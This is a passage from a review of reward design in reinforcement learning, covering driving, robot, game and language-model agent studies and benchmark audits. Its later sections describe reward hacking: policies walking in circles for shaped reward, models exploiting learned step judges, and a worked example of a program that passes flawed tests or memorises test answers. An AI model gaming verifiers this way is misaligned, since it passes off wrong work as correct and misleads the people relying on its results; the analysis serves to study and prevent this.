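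Matching the reward to the metric requires that someone has already written a good metric. CARLA's benchmark designers had written one and decided how many points to deduct for each infraction. On nuPlan, a second benchmark built from recorded traffic, the official score averages progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort in the ratio 5:5:4:2, and drops to zero for failures such as an at-fault collision. With its usual reward, CaRL scored 90.6 there in traffic that reacts to the car. Jaeger and colleagues then used a weighted sum copied from the metric and doubled the training data, and the score rose to 93.1. Part of that gain may come from the extra data, but their best result on this benchmark used the weighted sum.

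In preliminary experiments, the same sum worked badly in CARLA, because a parked car gets full marks for comfort, speed and time to collision. Whether the sum was a good reward depended on how the episode began, since a nuPlan car starts each clip already moving at the speed of the human driver it replaces.

nuPlan needed one more repair. Its clips last 15 seconds even if the car finishes the route sooner, and a car that has finished has no progress left to lose. Cars trained this way drove aggressively. The researchers gave 60 of the 100 available points simply for surviving to the end of the clip. As a side effect, a car that crashes halfway through both the route and the clip gets about 50 points and one that stays put gets 60, which is the order people would choose.

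### A simple and a complex reward in one simulator

Roach and CaRL differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of extra reward terms. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. As part of a benchmark named BehaviorBench, they trained two networks with the same architecture but different rewards in a fast simulator called PufferDrive. Both learned by self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the cars, over 100 billion steps of experience.

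The simple reward gives +1 for reaching the goal and −0.5 for leaving the road. A collision subtracts 0.5 plus a tenth of the car's speed in metres per second. Each of these events ends the car's trip, so this is a sparse reward with three terms, all describing results. The complex reward adds terms for comfort, lane alignment, lane position, speed, reversing and time. It also raises the fixed penalties from 0.5 to 3, so the two rewards differ in penalty size as well as number of terms.

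The simple reward ranks arriving above staying put and staying put above crashing. But at 10 metres per second the penalty for a crash is only 1.5, so without discounting, setting off earns the car more reward on average than staying put whenever its chance of arriving exceeds 60%. Under the complex reward's collision penalty that threshold would be 80%, before counting the smaller terms, which is still far below what a passenger would accept.

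The policy trained on the simple reward did well in difficult traffic. On 1,000 scenarios chosen for dense interaction, it outscored all three other baseline planners in every kind of traffic tested. Among a mixture of aggressive, normal and cautious drivers, it scored 51 out of 100, while PDM, a rule-based planner that picks the best of 15 possible trajectories, scored 25. On 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios with the same mixture of drivers, PDM led by 61 to 60.

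On nuPlan, the simple policy covered slightly more of the route than PDM, but it scored 39 for comfort against PDM's 95, and 67 overall against 92. CaRL, whose reward includes a comfort factor, scored 89 for comfort in the same test. CaRL and the simple policy differ in their training data and in many other ways, but the pattern is what one would expect from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes.

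Adding terms to the reward did not help the cars cope with unfamiliar drivers. The policy trained with the simple reward caused almost no collisions among copies of itself. Among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, its collision rate was about ten times higher and did not fall steadily with more training. The policy trained with the complex reward showed the same pattern, with a wider gap between the two collision rates. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the policies had adapted to their own driving habits through self-play.

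GigaFlow, a self-play system from 2025, addressed this weakness by varying the reward. Every car draws its own reward weights at the start of an episode, and the network receives those weights as an input. One network learns a range of driving styles and trains in traffic that includes all of them. The designer no longer has to fix the weights before training, but someone has to search for good ones afterwards. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, training took ten days and covered 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. Jaeger and colleagues report that GigaFlow scored 93.8 on nuPlan in reactive traffic, barely above the 93.1 of their own weighted sum. They also report that GigaFlow used a thousand times as many samples but similar total compute.

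BehaviorBench uses the same technique to create its aggressive, normal and cautious drivers. The cautious and normal drivers have the same collision penalty, yet the cautious one crashed slightly more often, which would be hard to predict from the reward weights. Distelzweig and colleagues think it causes accidents by hesitating in dense traffic.

### Robots that learn from reaching the goal

Some of the best evidence for sparse rewards dates from 2017, when Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI introduced hindsight experience replay, a way to learn from failed attempts. Suppose a robot arm is supposed to push a box to point A but pushes it to point B. The method stores the attempt twice, once as a failure to reach A and once as if B had been the goal, which makes it a success. After training on many such records, the robot can push a box to many places, including A.

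In their simplest test, the agent had to turn a row of bits into a target pattern by flipping one bit at a time. The reward was −1 per step until the pattern matched. A standard learner solved rows of up to 13 bits, and adding hindsight replay raised that to 50. The team then trained a simulated arm to push, slide, and pick and place objects. The reward was 0 when the object was within a small distance of its target and −1 otherwise. The learner solved all three tasks almost perfectly with hindsight replay and none without it. To make the pick-and-place task easier to learn, the team started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper.

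Andrychowicz and colleagues also replaced the sparse reward with several shaped ones based on the object's distance from its target. The robots could not learn any of the tasks with these rewards, with or without hindsight replay. One version rewarded each reduction in distance and penalized each increase equally, so a reward for going in circles can't explain the failure. The researchers suggested that the shaped rewards failed because they did not match the success test and because they penalized early clumsy pushes, which led some robots to learn not to touch the box at all.

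This is a strong result for sparse rewards, but much of the success came from hindsight replay. That method requires recomputing the reward for a different goal, which is easy when the goal is a location. A parcel robot that reaches the wrong door can still learn about reaching doors, but it learns little from breaking the vase and treating that as the goal. The researchers also accepted that a more specialised shaped reward could have worked, though designing it would have required a lot of knowledge about the task.

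In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Gautham Vasan and colleagues gave a reward of −1 at every step and ended the episode when the robot reached its goal, so the best policy is the fastest one. This minimum-time reward led to better policies than dense rewards did, in some cases even when the researchers scored them by the dense reward's own measure. Four different physical robots learned policies from scratch, using camera images, in two to three hours. How often the untrained policy reached the goal by chance was a good early sign of whether learning would succeed. As with any penalty per step, the design is safe only if the robot can't end the episode early by crashing.

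Without those early hits, an agent can fail to learn a task in the training steps it is given. Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, simplified the rewards in a set of simulated arm tasks, in some cases to a signal for picking up the object. Over nine versions of these tasks, plain PPO averaged 34.2% success within a fixed number of steps. On four tasks stretched to ten times the usual length, it scored 0%. These figures reflect how fast PPO learns as well as whether it can learn, since in one of the nine versions it had no success at the cut-off but learned the task later.

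They then added advice from a pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. In the weak-reward tests, the learner received occasional hints about which direction to move until its reward was clearly rising, and average success rose to 78.1%. On the stretched tasks, a version that kept the advice throughout training reached 40.3%. The pretrained model succeeded only about 40% of the time. Its advice entered through a separate part of the training objective, so the reward stayed as simple as before. Like hindsight replay, the advice gives the learner more information without adding a reward term that the designer must weigh against success.

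### Games with one result and games with many

Board games are the classic example of success with a reward based only on the outcome. DeepMind's AlphaZero, presented in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go from a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, it won 155 games and lost 6.

Three features of the setting made a single reward per game sufficient. AlphaZero played against itself, so its opponent was always equally strong, and wins and losses both stayed common. It knew the rules exactly and could search ahead. The search also provided detailed guidance at every move, because training pushed the network towards the moves that the search preferred. In addition, the reward measured exactly what the designers wanted, since the aim of chess is to win.

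OpenAI instead used a many-term reward to train OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. The system made around 20,000 decisions in a match of about 45 minutes. Its reward combined winning with gold, experience, kills, deaths, damage to buildings and other quantities, and the designers set all the weights by hand. To prevent both teams from gaining reward together, they subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each player's.

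OpenAI had tested a win-only reward in 2018, in a simpler one-on-one version of the game. Training took about ten times as long as with a shaped reward and stalled for a while in the middle. The agent reached 70 on a standard skill rating, the level of a semi-professional, while OpenAI's best agent with a shaped reward reached 90. A win-only reward was therefore enough to learn a complicated game to a high standard. The experiment doesn't show whether the same would be true of the five-player game, where matches are longer and each player has less influence on who wins.

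The sparse reward failed in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from the 1980s. The player earns the first points by reaching a key, which takes a long sequence of climbing ladders, jumping and avoiding a moving skull. DeepMind's DQN, which reached human level on many Atari games in 2015, scored zero on this one because random play almost never reaches the key. In 2018 OpenAI passed the average human score with random network distillation, which gives the agent an additional reward for seeing unfamiliar screens. This bonus is a second reward term, so it must be weighted against the game score.

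That weight can matter a great deal. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tried the same method on a small grid puzzle that PPO solved 99.8% of the time from the sparse reward alone. Success fell to 13.2% with a weight of 0.1 on unfamiliar views, but was 100% with a weight of 0.01.

### Rewards written by language models

Wang and colleagues mainly study whether a language model can take over writing reward terms. In their central puzzle, DoorKey, an agent in a grid must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The original reward comes only at the goal. PPO easily solved the 5×5 version, but on an 8×8 grid with the same rules and reward, it succeeded only 2.3% of the time after 3,000 episodes and 4.7% after another 1,500.

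The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, to write a reward function for each task. They trained ten agents per method and counted how often each reached the original goal.

| Task | Sparse reward only | Model's first attempt | After up to three revisions | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
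| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Added reward terms helped where the agent almost never found the goal by itself. On LavaGap and FourRooms, where it already succeeded fairly often, no added reward beat the sparse one. This is the pattern the theory of exploration suggests, and neither kind of reward was best on every task in the table.

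The model's first reward functions for the larger DoorKey grid varied widely in success. One gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles, collected a high reward and reached the goal about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding, and Randløv and Alstrøm made the same mistake with their bicycle. Wang's team trained five of the model's reward functions with five random seeds each. They estimated that the choice of function accounted for 96% of the variation in success, with an uncertainty range from 66% to 100%.

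For the revisions, the model received the results of a short training run and warnings about common mistakes. In a stricter control, the researchers gave three language models the same full instructions and list of mistakes before the first attempt, then compared first attempts with revised ones on two tasks. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the larger DoorKey grid, first attempts led to 91.1% success for Claude Opus 5 and 99.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Good instructions at the outset therefore seem to account for much of the improvement that had looked like learning from feedback.

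The researchers always judged the results by the sparse outcome. The language model could write any number of reward terms because they had a reliable count of how often the agent reached the goal. Simulated running has no yes-or-no success test, so their automatic checks found high reward with zero recorded successes and reported reward hacking every time. The model responded by removing terms that had been working.

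### The experiments by type of reward

Andrychowicz and colleagues come closest to changing only one property of the reward, because their sparse reward and their distance rewards all measure only where the object is. Most of the other comparisons change the number of terms and the frequency of reward at the same time, and several also change what the reward measures.

| Reward | Terms | When it pays | What it describes | Outcome |
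|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | One | Once | Result | Beat Stockfish |
| Dota 2, one against one, win only | One | Once | Result | Semi-professional level, about ten times slower to train |
| DoorKey 8×8, original reward | One | Once | Result | 2.3% success |
| BehaviorBench, simple | Three | Once | Results | Strong in dense traffic, poor comfort |
| Robot arm, hindsight replay | One | −1 per step away from the target | Result | Learned all three tasks |
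| Minimum time | One | −1 per step until the goal | Result | Better policies than dense rewards |
| Montezuma's Revenge, game score | One | Rarely | Partial results | DQN scored zero |
| Robot arm, distance rewards | One | Every step | Partial result | Learned none of the tasks |
| CaRL | One, scaled by penalty factors | Every step | Both | 38, then 64 with more training |
| Roach | Several | Every step | Mostly behaviour | 34, or 2 with larger mini-batches |
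| BehaviorBench, complex | Nine | Every step | Both | Wider gap in unfamiliar traffic |
| OpenAI Five | Many | Often | Mostly partial results | Beat the world champions |
| DoorKey 8×8, model-written terms | Several | Varies | Both | 58.3% at first, 97.6% after revision |

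## Experiments with language models on long tasks

Language models start training with a lot of skill, unlike most of the robots and game-playing agents in the last section, which started with none. Developers now train these models on tasks that take dozens of searches or commands, and a program checks the result at the end. Several studies from 2026 compare a single reward based on that check with rewards for partial success.

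### How training on a verified outcome works

A common method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. One update has four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task, often between 8 and 32. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A verifier scores each attempt, for example 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else.
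3. The training program works out each attempt's advantage, which is its score compared with the rest of the group: A = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. The program makes every token in the better attempts slightly more likely and every token in the worse ones slightly less likely. It also limits how far one update can move the model.

If two attempts out of eight succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage rises to +2.65.

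Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. An attempt whose only mistake is in the last of fifty commands gets −0.58 for all fifty, the same as one that went wrong at the start. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

The formula works with any score, so a designer can replace pass or fail with a score that includes partial credit and still give it only once, at the end. Papers on language models often call such a reward "dense", but in the terms used for the parcel robot it is more finely graded, not more frequent.

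### From marked steps to DeepSeek-R1

Early evidence favoured checking the steps, at least for some purposes. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers alone, using primary-school arithmetic problems. Both led to similar rates of wrong answers, and feedback on answers alone needed less human labelling. But getting correct steps as well as correct answers required either human feedback on the steps or a learned model that imitated it. With such feedback, 3.4% of the correct answers were reached through faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system.

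In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage for process supervision on competition mathematics. They trained one model to judge whole solutions and another to judge each step, using about 800,000 human labels for the steps. Each judge picked the solution it rated highest from up to 1,860 per problem. The step judge picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems and the whole-solution judge for 72.4%. Neither judge was used to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment measured how well the judges select solutions, not how well a model would learn from them.

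DeepSeek-AI (2025) answered part of that question in *DeepSeek-R1*. Rules rewarded its first model, R1-Zero, for correct final answers or programs that passed tests, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places. They did not score individual reasoning steps. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's success rate on single attempts rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The team had also tried rewarding individual steps, but found that steps were hard to define and to check automatically, and that a model could easily exploit a learned judge of its steps.

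R1-Zero often mixed languages in its reasoning, which made it hard to read. Rewarding correct answers doesn't measure whether a person can follow the reasoning, so for the later R1 model DeepSeek had to add a reward for the share of words in the target language. This slightly reduced performance, which DeepSeek accepted because people preferred the result. R1's final stage of reinforcement learning also used learned models of human preference to score responses to general requests that rules could not grade.

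R1 succeeded on tasks that a model completes in one long response. DeepSeek-AI reported it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate. The 2026 studies cover tasks more like software engineering, where the model acts, sees what happened and acts again.

### Four rewards for planning a trip

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) varies the reward while keeping the data, starting models and training settings the same. The test bed is TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency in which a model searches a database with six tools and then writes an itinerary. A program checks the itinerary against a list of commonsense rules, such as not inventing facts, and a list of the user's requirements, such as a budget or a diet. For each list, the program records the fraction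 of checks passed and whether the itinerary passed them all.

The four rewards use these results differently:

- SUCCESS gives 1 if the plan passes every check on both lists and 0 otherwise.
- MACRO gives 1 for each complete list and another 1 for success, so the only possible totals are 0, 1 and 3.
- SUM adds together all the partial and all-or-nothing scores.
- CURRICULUM starts as SUM and changes to SUCCESS during training.

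All four rewards come only at the end of an attempt, so the comparison tests how finely to grade the result but not when to give the reward.

The experiments used three sizes of Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Each model first learned to imitate 1,198 successful attempts by a stronger model, which averaged about nine tool calls each. It then trained on 1,000 travel requests, making eight attempts at each request in every round. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test trips that passed every check, followed by average accuracy on seven sets of factual questions. The models could search Wikipedia to answer those questions but had not trained on them.

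| Reward | Trips, 1.5B | Trips, 3B | Trips, 7B | Questions, 1.5B | Questions, 3B | Questions, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 | 11.5 | 30.7 | 41.9 |
| SUCCESS | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 | 21.8 | 31.6 | 38.7 |
| MACRO | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 | 25.6 | 34.2 | 42.9 |
| SUM | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 | 24.3 | 31.6 | 36.7 |
| CURRICULUM | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 | 41.1 |

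CURRICULUM did best on trips for the two smaller models, and SUM did best for the largest. Wu and colleagues suggest that small models need guidance early in training, while the 7B model can use detailed feedback throughout. They also note that SUCCESS never came first, and conclude that outcome feedback alone is not enough for long tasks.

That conclusion is stronger than the results justify. SUCCESS tripled the 7B model's score and came second at two of the three model sizes, trailing the best reward by 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points across the three. With 1,000 test trips, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of trips alone, and the paper gives one score per setting with no error bars. Repeating the training could easily change the ranking of the rewards.

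SUM scored 0.7 points below SUCCESS for the smallest model, 0.4 above it for the middle one and 1.9 above it for the largest. This pattern is also odd if the problem with SUCCESS is that too few attempts succeed, because partial credit should then help most where success is rarest.

For the smallest model, the learning algorithm mattered more than the reward. With MACRO, switching from GRPO to a method that starts extra attempts from points where the model is uncertain raised its score by 7.4 points, from 30.1% to 37.5%, while scores across the four rewards differed by at most 4.8 points. For the 7B model, plain GRPO did better than both more elaborate algorithms.

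On the factual questions, reinforcement learning with SUM lowered the 7B model's score by 5.2 points. Wu and colleagues think overly detailed rewards tied the model too closely to travel planning. But SUCCESS, the least detailed reward, also lowered the score, by 3.2 points, and only MACRO raised it. CURRICULUM came last on these questions at 1.5B and first at 3B. These results don't fit a simple rule about how much detail to reward.

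Before the imitation stage, the three models passed every check on at most 0.1% of trips, so SUCCESS would have given them almost nothing to learn from. The comparison therefore shows that a single sparse reward can work once a model has been taught to succeed some of the time. Training on too many hard tasks can undo that preparation. Even with CURRICULUM, which gives partial credit at the start, the 3B model scored 25.9% when trained only on requests with many requirements, compared with 49.9% when trained on a mixture of difficulties.

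### Rewarding progress when almost every attempt fails

In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) built 1,170 command-line environments for computing and mathematics tasks on which a capable model rarely succeeds. Their reference model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, took a median of 12.4 minutes per attempt, compared with two minutes or less for earlier training collections. An untrained Qwen model with 27 billion parameters fully solved 3.2% of the environments with one attempt at each. On 52% of attempts, it used up its 65,536-token allowance before submitting anything.

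In a closer test, the researchers used 12 versions of a task that involved rebuilding a shop's sales database from damaged files. The untrained model and a trained copy of it each made eight attempts at every version, giving 24 groups of eight attempts. All 192 attempts scored zero under a pass-or-fail reward, so no group gave the model anything to learn from. A progress score varied within every group.

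More than 3.2% of the training tasks may have been useful, because a task that the model failed once could still succeed in one of the 24 attempts per task that the team used in training. The closer test also covered only one kind of task. The token limit caused some of the zeros. In one attempt, the model completed the database but ran out of tokens before submitting it.

Progress is normally hard to measure because nobody knows what a half-finished solution should contain. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by building each task backwards from its answer. For the shop, a program creates a complete and correct set of customers, products and sales and writes it to files. It then damages the files, for example by duplicating some records and deleting others, and records what it changed. The model sees only the damaged files and the instructions. The grader has the original data, so it can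 work out the correct result of every stage.

After each turn, the grader compares the model's files with those results. Each stage has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A stage earns no more than the lowest score among the stages it depends on, so correct totals calculated from a wrong sales table earn nothing. The weighted sum is a potential Φ between 0 and 1, which rises as the model completes stages and falls if it damages finished work. The reward for each turn is a quarter of the change in Φ, and the model gets 1 more if it submits work that passes the final check. Over an attempt this adds up to

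R = (1 if the work passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ(final state).

This resembles the potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues, which does not change the optimal policy, but it deliberately drops the condition that the potential must be zero at the end. With that condition, every failed attempt would again have the same total reward.

The drawback is that partial credit changes the objective. A passing attempt always earns 1.25 and a failing one at most 0.25, so no single failure can outscore a success, but a policy that never passes can still earn a higher average reward than one that sometimes does. For example, a policy that passes 15% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing averages 0.19, while one that never passes but always finishes almost everything averages nearly 0.25. Training therefore favours the second policy.

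Hu and colleagues prove a limit on this distortion. If the less successful policy passes with probability p₁ and the better one with probability p₂, the reward can favour the wrong one only when

p₂ − p₁ < 0.25 × (1 − p₁) / 1.25,

which is never more than 0.2. That is reassuring for a model that succeeds half the time. It is much less so at a success rate of 3%, because the model could lose every success it has and remain well within the limit. The researchers answer that they report only results from the strict final check, along with partial scores from each benchmark's own grader, so any serious distortion would show up there.

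The weight of 0.25 also gives less protection than it seems to. In a group with no successes, progress is the whole objective, and GRPO divides the progress scores by their own spread, so weights of 0.25 and 10 produce the same advantages. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Yu Wang in which models trained this way collapsed because the extra term did not match the task. They argue that their method is safe because it measures progress against a known correct answer.

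As a control, the team trained a smaller, 9-billion-parameter model on the same tasks with only the final verdict as the reward. They tested it on 18 expert-written tasks, five times each. The benchmark's graders give partial marks from 0 to 1.

| Training of the 9B model | Average mark | Average of best marks in five attempts | Tasks fully solved in five attempts | GPU-hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
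| None | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 of 18 | – |
| Final verdict only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1 of 18 | 16.7 |
| Verdict plus change in progress | 0.29 | 0.40 | 2 of 18 | 9.0 |
| Verdict plus current progress, every turn | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1 of 18 | 9.7 |

Training on the final verdict alone brought no improvement and made each update take almost twice as much computing. The training program discards groups in which every attempt has the same score and samples new ones, which probably explains much of the extra computing. The gain from progress rewards is less certain, because it is 0.04 in the average mark and one more solved task, and the paper lists a single random seed.

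The reward in the last row of the table is based on the level of progress instead of the change in progress, so it has the same flaw as rewarding the parcel robot for waiting at a promising junction. As expected, attempts became longer, and more of them ran out of tokens before the model submitted its work.

The larger 27B model improved more clearly with progress rewards. It went from solving 3 of the 18 tasks in five attempts to solving 5. On 18 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder set of command-line problems, its average success rate rose from 4% to 10%. The control covers only the 9B model, so it can't show how much of the 27B model's improvement came from the progress reward and how much from the new training tasks.

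The quality of the verifier matters even when the reward is a plain pass or fail. The team had GPT-5.6 write verifiers for the same tasks using only the files the trained model could see. With these verifiers, the training program had to discard 88% of the groups, and the 9B model was slightly worse after training than before.

### A count of tests and a learned forecast

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, gave no reward during the attempt. Their model, a version of Qwen with 122 billion parameters, also works through a command line. When it finishes, a program runs the task's tests and gives one reward:

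r = number of tests passed / 20.

This is a single reward, but it depends on how many tests pass rather than on whether the whole task is solved. Half the training tasks have four tests or fewer, so a complete solution to a typical task earns about 0.2, while passing half the tests in a 20-test task earns 0.5. The designers chose a count over a percentage because they had tried to make each test represent a similar amount of work, so passing ten tests on a hard task would be a bigger achievement than passing two on an easy one.

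The reward has no bonus for finishing. On a task with 20 tests, a policy that always passes 19 averages 0.95, while one that passes all 20 on nine attempts out of ten and none on the tenth averages 0.90. The first policy scores higher though it never completes the task, whereas Hu and colleagues' reward would score the second much higher.

Yang and colleagues train a second network of the same size, called a critic or value function, to decide which commands deserve credit. The critic predicts the final reward from the attempt so far, and each token's advantage is the actual reward minus the prediction at that point. Suppose the critic predicts 0.3 at the start and 0.6 after the model finds the cause of a fault, and the attempt ends with a reward of 0.5. The tokens that led to the discovery get an advantage of about +0.2, and the tokens just after it get about −0.1. GRPO would have given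 them all the same advantage.

The critic also removes the need for a group of attempts at the same task, so each update uses one attempt at each of 512 different tasks. But the quality of the updates now depends on how accurate the critic's predictions are. In a run that started with an untrained critic, the predictions were at first so poor that using them added noise to the updates, and they still added noise at about half of the recorded steps. For the main run, the team trained the critic in advance, and its predictions then accounted for 71% to 86% of the variation in results.

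On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks with a strict pass mark, the model initially scored 43.8%, then 49.4% after imitating successful attempts and 64.0% after reinforcement learning. The last figure is somewhat inflated because it is the best of several checkpoints tested on the same benchmark. Most of the gain over imitation came from medium-difficulty tasks, where the success rate rose from 58% to 78%. On hard tasks it rose only from 30% to 33%, although partial credit was meant to help with tasks the model couldn't yet finish.

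The same team had tried a pass-or-fail reward first, and that run peaked at 47.2%. Counting tests may account for only part of the difference from 64.0%, because the earlier run also used different training tasks, started from the model before imitation and had an untrained critic. Any of these could explain much of the gap.

Rewarding a model for the number of tests it passes can also encourage it to keep working just to pass a few more. In trials with a smaller model, the number of turns grew uncontrollably. The large model's attempts doubled in length during training and then levelled off.

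### Tracing the verdict back to actions

Credit can be assigned to actions more precisely while rewarding only the final result. A verifier usually reaches its verdict by checking several things. For a flight booking, it might check that the booking went through, that the price was within budget and that the route was correct. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds which checks decided the verdict and which actions affected them, then adjusts the advantage of those actions by a limited amount. If it can't find a reliable link, it leaves the ordinary advantage unchanged.

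With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised success from 72.8% with GRPO to 91.0% on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and from 56.8% to 81.7% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The researchers report that rewarding the individual checks directly doesn't account for the improvement. GiGPO, another method that keeps the final verdict, compares actions that different attempts took in the same situation. It reached 86.7% on ALFWorld and 65.0% on WebShop.

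These gains suggest that some of the weakness people attribute to sparse rewards comes from giving every action in an attempt the same credit. Tracing can link an action to a check, but that link doesn't prove that the action caused the success, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The designer also has to identify the verifier's individual checks and connect them to the actions, which is harder when a person or another model gives the verdict.

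### Model size, starting skill and tasks with checklists

The studies differ in several ways that affect how well a single verdict works.

| Study | Model size | Success before reinforcement learning | Typical attempt | When the reward comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 1.5 to 7 billion | 7% to 20% of test trips | About 9 tool calls | At the end |
| Hu and colleagues | 27 billion | 3% of training tasks | 19 tool calls | Every turn and at the end |
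| Yang and colleagues | 122 billion | 49% of benchmark tasks | 10 turns, rising to 21 | At the end |

Pass-or-fail rewards did nearly as well as the alternatives in the travel study, where the models already succeeded fairly often. They brought no gain in Hu and colleagues' control, where successes were probably much rarer. The theory of exploration predicts this difference, but the two studies also used different models, tasks and algorithms, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the starting success rate.

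The larger models in the travel study also started with higher success rates, so size may have little to do with why different rewards worked best for them. A cleaner experiment would first equalize success rates, by giving a small model more examples to imitate and a large one fewer, and then compare the rewards.

None of these comparisons varies the length of a task while holding everything else fixed. Hu and colleagues' generators could do this, because they can increase the amount of data in a task while keeping its stages the same, but the team compared rewards only on the smallest versions. So far, the evidence mostly shows that tasks with few successes need more than a reward for the final outcome, not that longer tasks do.

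All the tasks also had subgoals that a program could list and check: travel requirements, database stages or software tests. Hu and colleagues selected for this property, leaving out open-ended requests to improve something and tasks that depend on live services, because their method needs a known correct answer. A designer who wants a model to run a business or find a promising research question has no such list. Someone would have to guess which intermediate steps deserve partial credit, and the success of progress rewards on well-specified tasks is little evidence that the guess would be good.

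## How outcome rewards have been gamed in language model training and use

A single reward given once per attempt keeps a system from collecting the same reward repeatedly within an attempt, but it can still exploit errors in the verifier. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that many training systems for language models give only rewards of 0 or 1 to make the verifier harder to exploit, though verifiers still accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones.

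An imperfect verifier's verdict is a proxy, and Skalse and colleagues' theorem shows that almost any proxy can be gamed in principle. In practice, the damage depends on which errors the verifier makes and whether the model can find them.

### A test suite that misjudges two programs

Suppose a model has to write a program that finds the median of a list. The median is the middle number when the list is sorted, or the average of the middle two if the list has an even length. The test suite runs the program on three lists and compares each printed result with the expected output.

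Program A sorts the list and takes the middle item, or the later of the two middle items when the length is even. Program B always averages the two middle items, which are the same item when the length is odd. Because B divides, it prints a decimal point.

| List | In the test suite? | Expected | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 7 | Yes | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 9 | Yes | 9 | 9 | 9.0 |
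| 5, 5, 2, 8, 1 | Yes | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 10 | No | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

Program A passes every test but gives wrong answers for many lists of even length. Program B fails every test because the tests compare text and "4.0" doesn't match "4", even though its answers are always correct. A third program could pass by storing the three test lists with their answers and computing nothing.

If a model writes both programs in the same group of attempts, GRPO makes the wrong one (A) more likely and the right one (B) less likely. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed would not help, since A passes all three and B passes none. The designer has to fix the tests by adding a list of even length and comparing numbers instead of text.

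Researchers call A's pass a false positive and B's failure a false negative.

### How often verifiers are wrong

OpenAI has audited two widely used sets of programming problems. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the code, and hidden tests check its fix. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description for at least 59.4% of the 138.

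In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. One suite imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so many valid fixes failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked work that the description left out. For example, one problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

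OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not cover the other 362 problems. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. Starting from failures was a good way to find false negatives but was unlikely to find false positives.

In July 2026 OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, while a panel of engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. In 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers chose as the main fault tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The agents chose this fault in 4.1%. A separate audit, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of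 unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. That range is compatible with OpenAI's estimate, because a task whose tests are too weak is broken but still solvable.

Developers use these sets to evaluate models, so the audits are evidence about training rewards only by analogy. A company may check its training tasks more carefully or less carefully than these sets were checked.

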